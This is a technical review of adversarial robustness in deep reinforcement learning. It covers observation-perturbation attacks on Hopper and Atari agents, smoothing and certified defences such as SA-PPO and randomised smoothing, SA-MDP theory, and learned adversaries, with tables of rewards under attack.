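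One solver, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to each gradient step to escape the minimum at the true observation. SA-PPO takes ten such steps, each a tenth of the budget long, and moves the result back into B(s) whenever it falls outside. The extra steps do not make training ten times as slow, because simulating the robot takes most of the time. The search finds a bad observation but not necessarily the worst one, so training may make the policy less sensitive to changes in the directions the search tends to find and leave it sensitive to changes in others.

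The other solver, *convex relaxation*, computes an upper bound on the true maximum. Its simplest form follows a range of values through the network. A unit in the first layer computes z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. If each input can change by up to ε, z can move by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) in either direction, the same sum that determines the strength of the gradient-sign attack. The unit's output function turns this range of z into a range of outputs, which the next layer takes as its inputs, and so on to the torques or scores.

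The resulting range always contains every output the attacker can cause, but it can be far too wide. Suppose two units copy the same input, which can vary between −ε and ε, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but the range calculation treats the two units as independent and gives −2ε to 2ε. Such overestimates grow from layer to layer.

A tighter relaxation keeps track of the shared inputs by using straight lines instead of ranges. If a unit outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and z can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, the graph of its output is a bent line, which makes the exact maximum hard to compute. The relaxation replaces the bent line with a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle contains the graph, so the maximum over it is at least as large as the true one, and because its sides are straight, the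 relaxed problem can be solved quickly.

Plain ranges take about twice the computation of a normal pass through the network, but they are so loose that training with them can become unstable. Zhang and colleagues combined ranges with lines, which takes a few times as long as a normal pass. When training pushes this upper limit down, the true maximum has to stay below it, which the noisy search cannot guarantee.

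### Results in 2020

Zhang and colleagues attacked each PPO agent in five ways: random noise, a critic attack, the maximal action difference attack, the Robust Sarsa attack and a mixture of the last two. Each cell below gives the natural reward followed by the lowest reward under any of the five attacks, averaged over 50 episodes. The attack budget was 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid and 0.05 for Walker2d.

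| Robot | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO, noisy search | SA-PPO, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 → 734 | 3,523 → 1,403 | 3,704 → 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 → 914 | 4,912 → 2,468 | 4,487 → 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 6,624 → 6,074 | 6,401 → 4,690 |

The largest gain was on Humanoid, a simulated person with 376 inputs, where the strongest attack cut the ordinary agent's reward by 83% but the best smoothed agent's by only 8%. This fits the linear explanation, in which attacks do more damage when there are more inputs, leaving more damage for smoothing to prevent. On Hopper, which has 11 inputs, the smoothed agents still lost most of their reward.

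Training the same algorithm twice can produce very different agents, so the researchers trained at least 15 per method on each robot. Most SA-PPO agents did better under attack than the ordinary ones. The five attacks did not include a learned adversary, the kind of attack that later did the most damage to an ordinary Hopper agent. The true worst-case results may therefore be well below the table's figures.

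A smoothed Hopper agent, trained with convex relaxation, earned a reward of 3,704 without an attack and 3,443 under the maximal action difference attack, which changes the torques as much as possible. Robust Sarsa, which looks for the most harmful torques, cut the reward to 1,236. Smoothing allowed only small changes to the torques, but these could still greatly reduce the reward when the attack selected the most harmful ones.

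Attackers can use smoothing too. The Robust Sarsa attack trains its own estimate of Q(s,a) by watching the agent, then searches for the false observation that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. If the estimate changes sharply between similar actions, its gradient is a poor guide for this search, so Zhang and colleagues penalise such changes. The attack cut the ordinary Hopper agent's reward to 779 with the penalty and 2,757 without it. On the ordinary Humanoid agent, the attack worked better without the penalty and cut the reward to 716, so the 884 in the table overstates that agent's robustness.

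On Atari, the attacker could change each pixel by 1/255 and took ten gradient steps per frame:

| Game | Ordinary DQN | SA-DQN, gradient search | SA-DQN, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → −21 | 21 → 21 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway | 34.0 → 0 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 30.0 → 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 → 56 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

In Pong, 21 is the highest score and −21 the lowest, so the ordinary agent went from winning every point to losing every point. Both smoothed agents still won every point. Against the agents trained with convex relaxation, 50 gradient steps per frame did no more damage than 10. On the same graphics card, an ordinary agent took 15 hours to train, while an SA-DQN agent took about 40 hours with gradient search and 50 with convex relaxation.

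Smoothing had a mixed effect on the natural reward. The Freeway agent trained with convex relaxation lost about an eighth of its score, but smoothing raised the natural reward on Humanoid, and smoothed DDPG agents for Walker2d scored 4,540 without an attacker, compared with 1,870 for ordinary ones. The gains may arise because a smooth policy generalises better to states it has rarely seen, which matters most when the robot is hard to train. Part of the benefit may therefore be unrelated to attacks.

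These results, most clearly those on Atari, support the view that the vulnerability to attack comes from the network. They also compare well with the adversarial training of the time, in which agents trained on attacked observations and often failed to learn the task at all.

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, pursue the same aim with a framework called RADIAL. SA-PPO and SA-DQN add a separate penalty for changes in the output to the usual loss, whereas RADIAL builds the perturbation into an adversarial loss, which measures how high the training loss can become within the perturbation budget. RADIAL works with DQN, A3C and PPO. They report that it produced more robust agents than earlier methods, with less computation, on Atari games, MuJoCo robots and ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. They also propose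 Greedy Worst-Case Reward, which estimates the reward under the worst possible sequence of perturbations without depending on any particular attack, though the true worst case could be lower than the estimate.

### Proving that an action stays the same

Convex relaxation can also produce certificates. For a DQN agent in state s, it gives an upper limit on Q(ŝ,a) − Q(ŝ,a*) that holds for every ŝ in B(s). If this limit is zero or less for every other action a, no attack within the budget can change the agent's choice in that state. This guarantee includes attacks not yet invented, which testing cannot cover.

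Zhang and colleagues checked every action their agents took in 50 test episodes, again with a budget of 1/255 per pixel. They certified all actions in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner for agents trained with convex relaxation. They certified none for agents trained with gradient search, including the Pong agent whose score did not fall under attack. A missing certificate therefore doesn't mean that an attack exists, since the relaxation may be too loose for a network that wasn't trained to keep it tight. Similarly, the RoadRunner agent trained with convex relaxation scored about 44,600 both with and without an attacker, even though more than half of its actions had no certificate.

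If every action in an episode has a certificate, the total reward has one too. The first action stays the same, so the next state stays the same, and so does the next action, through to the end of the episode. This extends the Pong result from single frames to whole games, but only to games that start as the tested ones did, because a different start leads to frames that nobody has checked.

A few uncertified actions are enough to break this chain. If n states have no certificate and the attacker can force any of m actions in each, finding the worst case requires running about mⁿ episodes. For a 1,000-step episode with m = 2, BankHeist's rate of uncertified steps would give 16 such steps and about 65,000 episodes to run, while RoadRunner's rate would give 525 steps and about 10¹⁵⁸ episodes.

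A 2020 method called CARRL uses the same kind of calculation to choose actions. As *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) summarises it, CARRL computes a lower limit on each action's score over all the states that could have produced the current observation, then takes the action with the highest lower limit. This needs no retraining, but the agent has to run the relaxation at every step.

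Torques vary continuously, so an attacker can nearly always change them a little, and a certificate can only limit the size of the change. For smoothed DDPG agents on Hopper, Zhang and colleagues proved that the attacker could move a torque only within a range 0.025 wide on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. For ordinary agents, the proven range averaged 1.448 out of a possible 2, even with a tighter relaxation.

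Yet the strongest attack cut the reward of a smoothed DDPG agent on Hopper from 3,128 to 1,202. Since the proven range is an average, the damage may come from a few states where the torques can change much more. If not, many tiny errors in a harmful direction must have added up until the robot fell. In either case, the reward fell despite a proof that the average torque hardly changes, which is difficult to explain if the network's only fault is overreacting to small changes.

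Theorem 5 doesn't close the gap either. For SA-PPO on Hopper, the relaxation limits the KL divergence to 0.123, compared with 32 for ordinary PPO. The inequality D ≤ √(KL/2) then limits D to 0.25, about 50 times too large for the theorem to be informative. On Humanoid, where smoothing worked best, the KL limit is 3.5, and the inequality gives a limit above 1, which adds no information because D can never exceed 1.

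### Sensitivities that remain after smoothing

Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, examines how smoothing affects the sensitivities of Atari agents. Korkmaz classes SA-DQN as adversarial training because it trains against the worst perturbation within a set limit, and compares SA-DQN agents with ordinary ones on Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner.

One test used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that switches the agent's action. Korkmaz split each change into spatial frequencies, which range from low (broad patches of slightly lighter or darker image) to high (fine speckle that varies from pixel to pixel). The changes lay more in the low frequencies for smoothed agents than for ordinary agents.

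Another test zeroed one pixel at a time and recorded how much value the agent would lose by taking the action it now preferred, judged by its scores for the unaltered image. The maps of these losses differed between the ordinary and smoothed agents. In RoadRunner, the ordinary agent was most sensitive to several rows of pixels in an area the player can't reach, and the smoothed agent to a single column elsewhere. In BankHeist, both were sensitive to the fuel gauge, which matters because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out.

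Korkmaz measured how concentrated the maps were by dividing the sum of the losses by their Euclidean length. If k pixels matter equally and the rest not at all, this ratio is √k. In Pong it fell from 49.8 for the ordinary agent to 1.95 for the smoothed one, equivalent to a drop from about 2,500 equally important pixels to about four. In RoadRunner it fell from 33.1 to 11.3, equivalent to a drop from about 1,100 pixels to 130. Korkmaz concludes that this kind of training removes sensitivity to some features and creates sensitivity to others.

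The pixel maps suggest that the agents may have new weak points outside SA-DQN's budget of 1/255. They do not contradict its results within that budget, because turning a bright pixel black is a far larger change. The experiments measured changes in actions and scores instead of lost reward, so they do not show how much an attacker would gain from these weak points.

Korkmaz also makes the stronger claim that Carlini–Wagner perturbations smaller than 1/255 overcome the certified defence. Switched actions alone do not establish this. The certificates cover particular actions, and in RoadRunner more than half of the actions had none, so an attack could switch many of them without contradicting any proof. Agents trained with gradient search had no certificates, and Korkmaz does not specify which solver trained the agents in the study. An attack would refute a certificate only if it stayed within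 the budget and switched an action that the relaxation had certified for the same network. The finding is still a fair reason not to call an agent certified merely because of how it was trained.

### Proving a minimum total reward

To limit the loss of total reward directly, researchers mostly use *randomised smoothing*. It leaves the network's weights alone and adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before the policy acts on it. Without an attacker, the policy receives draws from a bell curve centred on the true state s. An attacker who adds δ to the observation only moves the centre of that curve to s + δ. If the shift is small compared with the width σ of the noise, the two curves overlap so much that the policy receives nearly the same inputs either way. The total variation distance between them is

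D = 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the shift and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

If the total reward always lies between 0 and M, its average can't fall by more than M × D. In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to balance a pole and earns 1 per step for up to 500 steps. Suppose it averages 450 with a noise width of 0.2, and the attacker shifts the first observation by a length of 0.1. Then D is about 0.20 and the average stays above 350. For a shift of 0.4, D is 0.68 and the guarantee falls to about 110. This argument requires no knowledge of the network or the physics, so it works for large networks where convex relaxation becomes too loose.

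An attacker can also change later observations and adapt to what has happened so far. Li and colleagues review how earlier methods deal with this. In 2021 Kumar, Levine and Feizi proved that their certificate only has to account for an attacker who spends the whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation. CROP, from 2022, instead lists the actions an attacker could force during an episode, which gives tighter limits on the reward but requires searching many possible episodes. It can also certify single actions of a smoothed agent, based on the best action's lead over the second best. ReCePS, from 2024, computes limits on total reward for several ways of measuring the perturbation, including by how many numbers the attacker changes.

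Reward certificates of this kind usually set one budget for the whole episode, not a new one at each step. The attacks on Hopper change 11 readings by up to 0.075 in each of 1,000 steps, so the combined change can have a Euclidean length of 0.075 × √11,000, or about 7.9. Li and colleagues compute certificates on other tasks for total budgets between 0 and 1, which would be too small to cover the Hopper attacks.

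The agent must also act on noisy observations when nobody is attacking it, which lowers its reward. More noise makes the guarantee fall more slowly as the attack budget grows, but the guarantee then starts from a lower natural reward. The average reward is estimated from sampled episodes, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, usually close to 100%. With the inequality that Li and colleagues use, 99% confidence from 10,000 episodes requires subtracting about 1.6% of the possible reward range from the estimated average.

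An average can hide rare disasters. Li and colleagues, whose paper appeared in September 2026, therefore certify a quantity that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. For a total reward X it is

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)]

with β below zero. When β is close to zero, this is roughly the average of X plus β/2 times its variance, so a negative β marks down policies with unpredictable results. A policy that always earns 0.5 is worth 0.5. One that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability has the same average, but at β = −0.6 it is worth only 0.43.

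Li and colleagues replace the set of episode distributions that the attacker can cause with a larger set that is easier to handle, consisting of all distributions within a certain statistical distance of the undisturbed one. The worst case over this larger set is at least as bad as the true one, so the result is still a valid lower limit. Finding it requires optimising only two numbers, whatever the size of the network. The method can measure the perturbation by its Euclidean length or by the sum of its absolute changes, and in both cases it assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Li and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that an early error affects everything afterwards, but this does not prove that an attack spread over the episode can't do more harm.

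They tested the method on CartPole, on a simulated moon landing and on a machine that wears out and needs repair. In each, they trained agents with different degrees of risk aversion and compared the certified limits. Risk-averse training generally raised the limits, especially at large budgets, even when the certificate was for the plain average. Too much caution lowered them again. On the moon landing, the limits improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8.

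The machine example shows why caution can help. The machine's wear rises from 0 to 10, and a repair costs 2, or 5 once the wear has reached 9. The best policy is to repair once the wear passes a threshold, and a risk-averse agent learns a lower threshold. This makes it more likely to repair the machine in time even if a false reading makes the machine look less worn than it is. An extremely cautious agent spends too much on early repairs. The lower threshold makes the agent more robust by changing its decision rule, even if its network is no smoother.

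## The view that the decision rule is weak even without a network

A policy that is best when every observation is true can perform badly when some are false. In the repair example, the best threshold for true readings leaves no margin for a reading that understates the wear. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that ordinary training rewards an agent for its performance on accurate observations, so it does not favour policies that would still do tolerably well after a false one. If that is the fault, it should appear in any agent trained this way, even one without a network, so they tested an agent whose policy is a table.

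### A gridworld without a network

The agent moves from cell to cell in a small grid. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping on a trap gives a reward of −1, but the episode continues. The policy is a table that lists one action for each cell. Zhang and colleagues computed it by policy iteration, which evaluates a policy, changes every entry where another action has a higher value, and repeats until nothing changes. In a grid this small, the result is exactly optimal, so there is no approximation error for an attacker to exploit. Without an attacker, the agent easily reaches the target.

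The attacker may report a neighbouring cell (up, down, left or right) in place of the true one, and so chooses among the actions that the table lists for those cells.

Suppose a trap lies directly to the right of cell C, and cell D lies directly below C. The table sends the agent up from C, to pass above the trap, and right from D, to pass below it. Both entries are correct, but if the attacker reports D while the agent is in C, the agent goes right and lands on the trap.

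In the grid that Zhang and colleagues used, the optimal attacker could repeatedly bring the agent back to a trap. They give the agent's reward as minus infinity. This must be the undiscounted total, because with their discount factor of 0.9, a trap at every second step lowers the discounted total by about 5.3, and even a trap at every step would lower it by only 10.

Smoothing does not help here. If a table gives the same action in every pair of neighbouring cells, it gives the same action everywhere, and an agent that always goes right will reach the target only if the target is in its row.

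### Three states and a coin

The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues contains an even smaller example, which can be solved by hand. There are three states and two actions, staying and moving on:

| True state | Reward for staying | Reward for moving on | Moving on leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | 1 | S2 |
| S2 | 1 | 0 | S3 |
| S3 | 1 | 0 | S1 |

When the agent observes the true state, the best policy is to move on from S1 and stay in S2 and S3. This policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, so its value from any starting state is 100 at γ = 0.99.

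The attacker may report any state as any other. Against this policy, the attacker reports S2 when the agent is in S1, and S1 when it is in S2 or S3. In S1, the agent acts as if it were in S2 and stays forever, earning nothing. From S2 or S3 it moves on, also earning nothing, until it reaches S1. The policy's value drops from 100 to 0 in all three states.

An agent that ignores its observations and tosses a fair coin at each step earns half a point per step on average, whatever the attacker reports. Its value is 50 from every state. This policy is an extreme case of the smooth policy in Theorem 5 because its action probabilities do not depend on the observation, so D and the loss to an attack are both zero. However, it earns only half the reward available without an attacker.

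There are eight deterministic policies, meaning policies that always take the same action for a given report. Six of them stay for some reports and move on for others. The attacker can then trigger whichever action is wrong in the true state, so all six earn nothing. The other two take the same action for every report. Here are the values of the main policies under the optimal attacker:

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
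|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for true observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Weighted coin, stays 90% of the time | 61 | 66 | 63 |

Zhang and colleagues used only the fair coin. The same equations give higher values in every state for the weighted coin, because an agent using it spends more time collecting rewards in S2 and S3 and still eventually leaves S1.

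### No policy is best from every state

Zhang and colleagues draw two theorems from this example. In an ordinary Markov decision process, for every random policy there is a deterministic one that does at least as well from every state, so designers can ignore random policies without losing performance. Theorem 3 of the 2020 paper shows that this need not hold in an SA-MDP, because no deterministic policy in the example does as well as the fair coin from all three states.

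The words "from all three states" matter because always staying beats the fair coin from S2 and S3. If each episode starts in a random state, always staying averages about 67 and the fair coin averages 50. The coin beats every deterministic policy if the episode starts in S1, where the best deterministic policy earns 33.7.

By Theorem 4, an SA-MDP may have no best memoryless policy. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current report alone, and a best policy is at least as good as every other policy from every state. A best policy would have to earn 100 from S2 and S3, since always staying does. The agent must therefore stay whenever the report is S2 or S3. It must also stay when the report is S1, because otherwise the attacker could report S1 while the agent is in S2 and make it leave. The only candidate is therefore always staying, but that earns nothing from S1, where the coin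 earns 50.

The theorem left open whether a policy with memory could do better. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, used the same three states to prove that it cannot. To earn anything from S1, an agent must at some point try moving on, perhaps after a long run of reports of S1. But an attacker can produce the same run of reports while the agent is in S3. The agent then moves on from S3 and loses reward that it would have earned by always staying. However much the agent remembers, it cannot tell the two cases apart, because its records are identical in both.

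Kaplowitz and colleagues also proved that, with finitely many states and actions and a fixed distribution of starting states, a best policy with memory always exists. There may be no single policy that is best for every possible start, but this is less of a problem when the designer knows how episodes begin, as is usually the case.

### Why memory helps

Suppose the attacker's strategy is fixed and the agent knows it. If the attacker pushes the robot and the agent can see the true state, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The problem is harder when the attacker falsifies observations. Two different states can then produce the same observation, so the agent may not know which state it is in, even when it knows exactly how the attacker falsifies observations.

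A standard model for problems of this kind is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation o drawn with a fixed probability O(o|s) that depends on the true state s. An SA-MDP with a fixed attacker ν is a POMDP in which O(ŝ|s) = ν(ŝ|s) (Lemma 2 of the 2021 paper). The best policy for a POMDP generally depends on past observations and actions as well as the current observation, so *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) defines a POMDP policy as a mapping from histories to actions.

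The agent can condense its history into a *belief* b(s), the probability that it is in each state s. After taking action a and receiving the report ŝ, it updates the belief to

b′(s′) ∝ ν(ŝ|s′) × Σₛ p(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum is the probability of arriving in s′ given the agent's previous belief. The factor ν(ŝ|s′) is the probability that the attacker would report ŝ if the agent were in s′.

In the illustration with the trap, the attacker reports D both when the agent is in C and when it is in D. A memoryless agent has to use the same action in both cells. Going right from C leads into the trap, and going up from D means a detour. If the agent remembers moving right from the cell to the left of C, the sum is 1 for C and 0 for D, so the agent is certainly in C and should go up, whatever the report.

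Zhang and colleagues solved the gridworld as a POMDP with SARSOP, a program for small problems of this type. The solution is a *finite state controller* with eight internal states. The internal state is the agent's memory. It determines the action, and the next report determines which internal state follows. Eight states amount to three bits of memory, which were enough for the agent to earn close to the full reward under attack.

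However, the solver worked against one fixed attacker, which had been optimal against the original table. An attacker who studied the new controller might find other false reports that work. In the three-state example, an agent that knows the attacker's strategy can interpret the reports in reverse, moving on when it receives S2 and staying when it receives S1. It needs no memory and earns the full 100 from every state. But if the attacker then switches to reporting S1 and S2 truthfully and S3 as S2, the agent earns nothing again. So a good result against a fixed attacker shows only that the agent has solved that attacker's POMDP, which is much weaker than robustness.

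An attacker can also have memory. Kaplowitz and colleagues built a two-step game in which the agent picks an action, chance draws one of three states, the attacker reports either that state or one particular neighbour, and the agent acts again. Under best play, the agent's value is 0.25 when neither side has memory and 0 when both do, because the attacker can then choose its report based on the agent's first action. Memory cannot hurt an agent facing a given attacker, since the agent can ignore it, but the agent can still do worse if the attacker gains memory too.

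Finding the best policy with memory also takes a lot of computation. On the randomly generated games that Kaplowitz and colleagues tested, every two extra steps multiplied the solving time by 20 to 30, and a ten-step game with 3.1 million states took 2,200 seconds. Hopper has 1,000 steps per episode and continuous states. For tasks of that size, Zhang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, instead of computing exact solutions.

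### Whether robots and video games have the same weakness

The gridworld shows that a decision rule can be weak without a network, but it does not show how much of the damage in Hopper or Pong comes from such weakness. In a grid ten cells wide, a shift of one cell is a tenth of the width and often changes which action is best. The three-state example is more extreme because the attacker may report any state.

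Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that under realistic attacks, which have a small budget, the true state and the reported one usually have the same best action. The ordinary optimal policy, which takes the best action for the reported state, would then already be robust. On this view, agents are vulnerable because the network fails to represent that policy accurately.

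Li and colleagues define B*(s) as the states in B(s) that have the same best action as s. If the attacker may only report states from B*(s), the ordinary optimal policy is also optimal under attack. This is nearly true by definition, so the argument depends on how often B*(s) is smaller than B(s). An earlier version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), assumed that the two were equal. In the 2025 paper, they prove that the two can differ only within a distance ε of a state where two actions tie for best or where the optimal action values jump. They estimate the volume of this region as roughly εᵈ for a state with d readings, which would make it negligible.

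The estimate of εᵈ looks far too low. If the action values are continuous, a surface of ties must separate a region where one action is best from a region where another is best. A layer of thickness ε around a surface has a volume proportional to ε, whereas εᵈ would be right if the ties were isolated points. With ε = 0.05 and d = 11 readings, εᵈ is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is far smaller than ε. Volume may also be the wrong measure, because an agent can cross such surfaces many times in an episode and an attacker can steer it towards them. The theory also assumes a finite list of actions, but Hopper's best torques probably change a little with almost every change in the readings.

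Li and colleagues explain more convincingly how a network can play well and still be fragile. Ordinary training reduces the average error in the action values. A network could be badly wrong in very thin slices of the state space, spaced so closely that every state has one within ε. The slices would hardly affect the average error or the natural reward, but the attacker could always report a state inside one. They prove that this can happen for some decision processes however small the average error is, and that in the same processes a small *maximum* error limits the vulnerability to states near where the best action changes. They then trained DQN agents to reduce an approximation of the maximum error. On four Atari games, these agents scored about the same with and without an attack of ten gradient steps per frame.

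Even Zhang and colleagues, who hold that decision rules have weaknesses of their own, think the network is likely to be the main weakness in Atari games. This makes sense because the usual perturbation budget in Atari is too small to turn one real frame into another.

Hopper is more like the gridworld, because the attacker removes information. If an attacker slightly alters the reported height or tilt, the result is usually a state the robot could really be in, and no network could tell from that one report that it is false. The agent therefore needs either a decision rule that allows for the error or a memory that helps it detect the error. Experiments are needed to show whether the loss of information is large enough to matter in practice.

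Kaplowitz and colleagues calculated the loss without a network for Freeway, a video game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. They listed every situation that an agent could reach within 12 decisions spaced 30 frames apart. From the usual start, the best policy was a fixed sequence of moves that required no observations, so no false frame could affect it. They therefore started the game at one of two moments, with equal probability, whose frames were close enough for the attacker to pass one off as the other.

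| Freeway, 12 decisions | Agent's value |
|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.857 |
| Attacker and agent both with memory | 0.817 |
| Attacker and agent both without memory | 0.759 |

Without memory, the agent loses 11% of its value to the attack, and with memory on both sides it loses 5%. These losses come only from missing information. They are small compared with the loss of the ordinary DQN agent on Freeway, which lost its whole score to an attack of 1/255 per pixel, even though the attack budget here was much larger. The Euclidean distance between the two starting frames was 487 brightness levels, and changing every pixel by one level would cover only about 183. However, the 11% loss is for an agent that plays as well as possible against the attacker, and an agent trained only on true frames could lose more.

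## An adversary trained without access to the network

Zhang and colleagues could compute the optimal attacker exactly for the gridworld because it is small. Hopper is too large for that, so in 2021 they trained a neural network to attack the agent, using PPO, the same algorithm that trains the agents. Of the black-box attacks, this one did the most damage to the ordinary Hopper agent. ATLA trains agents against an adversary of this kind.

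### The attack as a reinforcement learning problem

Suppose the agent has finished training and its policy π no longer changes. For the attacker, the agent is then part of the environment, and each false observation leads to a new true state. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 (Lemma 1) that this is an ordinary Markov decision process whose best policy is the optimal adversary ν*. It has these parts:

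- The states are the true states s.
- An action is a false observation ŝ.
- The probability of the next state s′ is p̂(s′|s,ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s,a), which merges the agent's choice of action with the physics.
- The attacker's reward at each step is minus the agent's reward.
- If ŝ lies outside B(s), the attacker instead receives a constant C, which is so low that cheating never pays.

If the agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, any C below −100 is low enough. The worst total an attacker can get while staying within the budget is −100, which happens when the agent earns the full reward at every step. Exceeding the budget gives the attacker a lower total than that, even if the agent earns nothing afterwards.

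Write Ṽ(s) for the agent's value under the optimal adversary. It satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γṼ(s′)]

where R(s,a,s′) is the agent's reward for the step. The equation can be solved by starting with any guess for Ṽ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

In the three-state example, suppose an agent moves on 90% of the time when the report is S1, and stays 90% of the time when it is S2 or S3. With true reports it earns 0.9 per step on average, so its value is 90. Now suppose its value under attack is 10 in every state. In S2, a true report gives 0.9 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.8 and a false report of S1 gives 0.1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10, so the minimum equals the assumed value. The same calculation works in S1 and S3, so 10 is the solution.

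Because the attacker faces an ordinary decision process, an optimal adversary is guaranteed to exist and needs neither memory nor randomness. The agent's problem has no such guarantee. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the construction to agents with memory and to attackers who can also interfere in other ways, such as changing the agent's actions. It also shows that the time needed to compute an optimal attack, and the number of samples needed to learn one, grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

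These guarantees don't hold for a neural network trained with PPO on a robot with continuous readings, so Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing their trained adversaries.

### One step of the algorithm

The adversary is a network the same size as the agent's. It receives the true readings and outputs a normal distribution for each one, from which the algorithm draws a proposed change to that reading. Learning a change is easier than learning a complete false observation because B(s) is a small region around s.

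Here is one step for a single Hopper reading, in rescaled units with the usual budget of 0.075. The reward and the next reading are made up for illustration.

1. The true reading is 0.40.
2. The adversary proposes to add 0.20.
3. The algorithm clips the change to 0.075.
4. The agent receives 0.475 and chooses its torques.
5. The simulator applies those torques to the robot, whose true reading is still 0.40. The agent earns a reward of 2.8, and the next true reading is 0.43.
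6. The algorithm stores the true reading (0.40), the proposed change (0.20), the adversary's reward (−2.8) and the next reading (0.43).

Clipping keeps the adversary within B(s), so it replaces the constant C in the lemma. The next false reading starts from 0.43, so although the robot's true state can drift, the observation is never more than 0.075 from it, however long the attack lasts.

After a batch of such steps, PPO makes the adversary more likely to propose changes that were followed by unusually low rewards for the agent, while the agent's weights stay fixed. The algorithm only needs to run the agent and record what happens, so it works the same way whether the agent's network is smooth, jagged or replaced by a table.

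### What a gradient attack overlooks

The strongest gradient attack that Zhang and colleagues had designed by 2020 was Robust Sarsa. Its name comes from Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns from sequences of state, action, reward, next state and next action. The attacker first records the undisturbed agent and trains a network Q(s,a) on the recordings to reduce

Σ [r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [Q(s,â) − Q(s,a)]²

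The first sum fits the estimate to the rewards the agent received. The second, weighted by λ, is the smoothness penalty that made the attack much stronger on the ordinary Hopper agent. During the attack, gradient steps through the policy network change ŝ to lower Q(s, π(ŝ)), where s is the true state.

Because PPO learns only V(s), the older critic attack on PPO agents searches for the observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ), meaning one that resembles a bad situation. The agent's response to that observation may be harmless in the robot's actual situation.

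Robust Sarsa avoids this mistake, but even a perfect Q(s,a) gives the expected return only for an agent that takes action a and then sees true observations for the rest of the episode. The attack therefore chooses each false observation as if it were the last. Suppose one false observation would make a robot stumble and lose 5 points, while another would make it lean and lose 1 point if it could then recover undisturbed. A second false observation would make the leaning robot fall and lose 500 points, but the attacker could not make it fall after a stumble. Robust Sarsa chooses the stumble because it ignores the second false observation, so it misses the optimal attack, which starts with the lean.

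By the lemma, Robust Sarsa with a perfect Q and a perfect search would be the first round of policy iteration for an attacker that starts by reporting the true state. Later rounds would account for the attack continuing. A learned adversary can approximate those later rounds because its objective includes all later damage, discounted in the same way as the agent's reward.

The learned adversary is also at a disadvantage because PPO has to find harmful changes by trying random ones, whereas a gradient-based attack can calculate them directly. Trial and error is feasible with Hopper's 11 readings but much harder with the 28,224 numbers in an Atari input.

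### Six attacks on four robots

Zhang and colleagues compared the learned adversary with five other attacks at the usual budgets. The targets were ordinary PPO agents and agents smoothed with SA-PPO. For each combination of robot and training method, they trained 21 agents and chose the one with median robustness against four of the older attacks. Each figure is the average total reward over 50 episodes:

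| Agent | No attack | Random noise | Critic | Maximal action difference | Transfer (Snooping) | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 2,234 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,710 | 3,789 | 2,652 | 2,509 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 2,786 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 4,875 | 3,668 | 3,928 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
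| Ant, PPO | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 3,668 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,805 | 4,662 | 4,079 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 1,637 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,589 | 3,624 | 3,616 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

The learned adversary produced the lowest reward in every row. Its lead was largest on the ordinary Ant and HalfCheetah agents because it made the robots move backwards, which the reward function penalizes, while Robust Sarsa brought them almost to a standstill and left them a small positive reward. Robust Sarsa came second in seven of the eight rows, as expected of an attack that approximates the first round of policy iteration.

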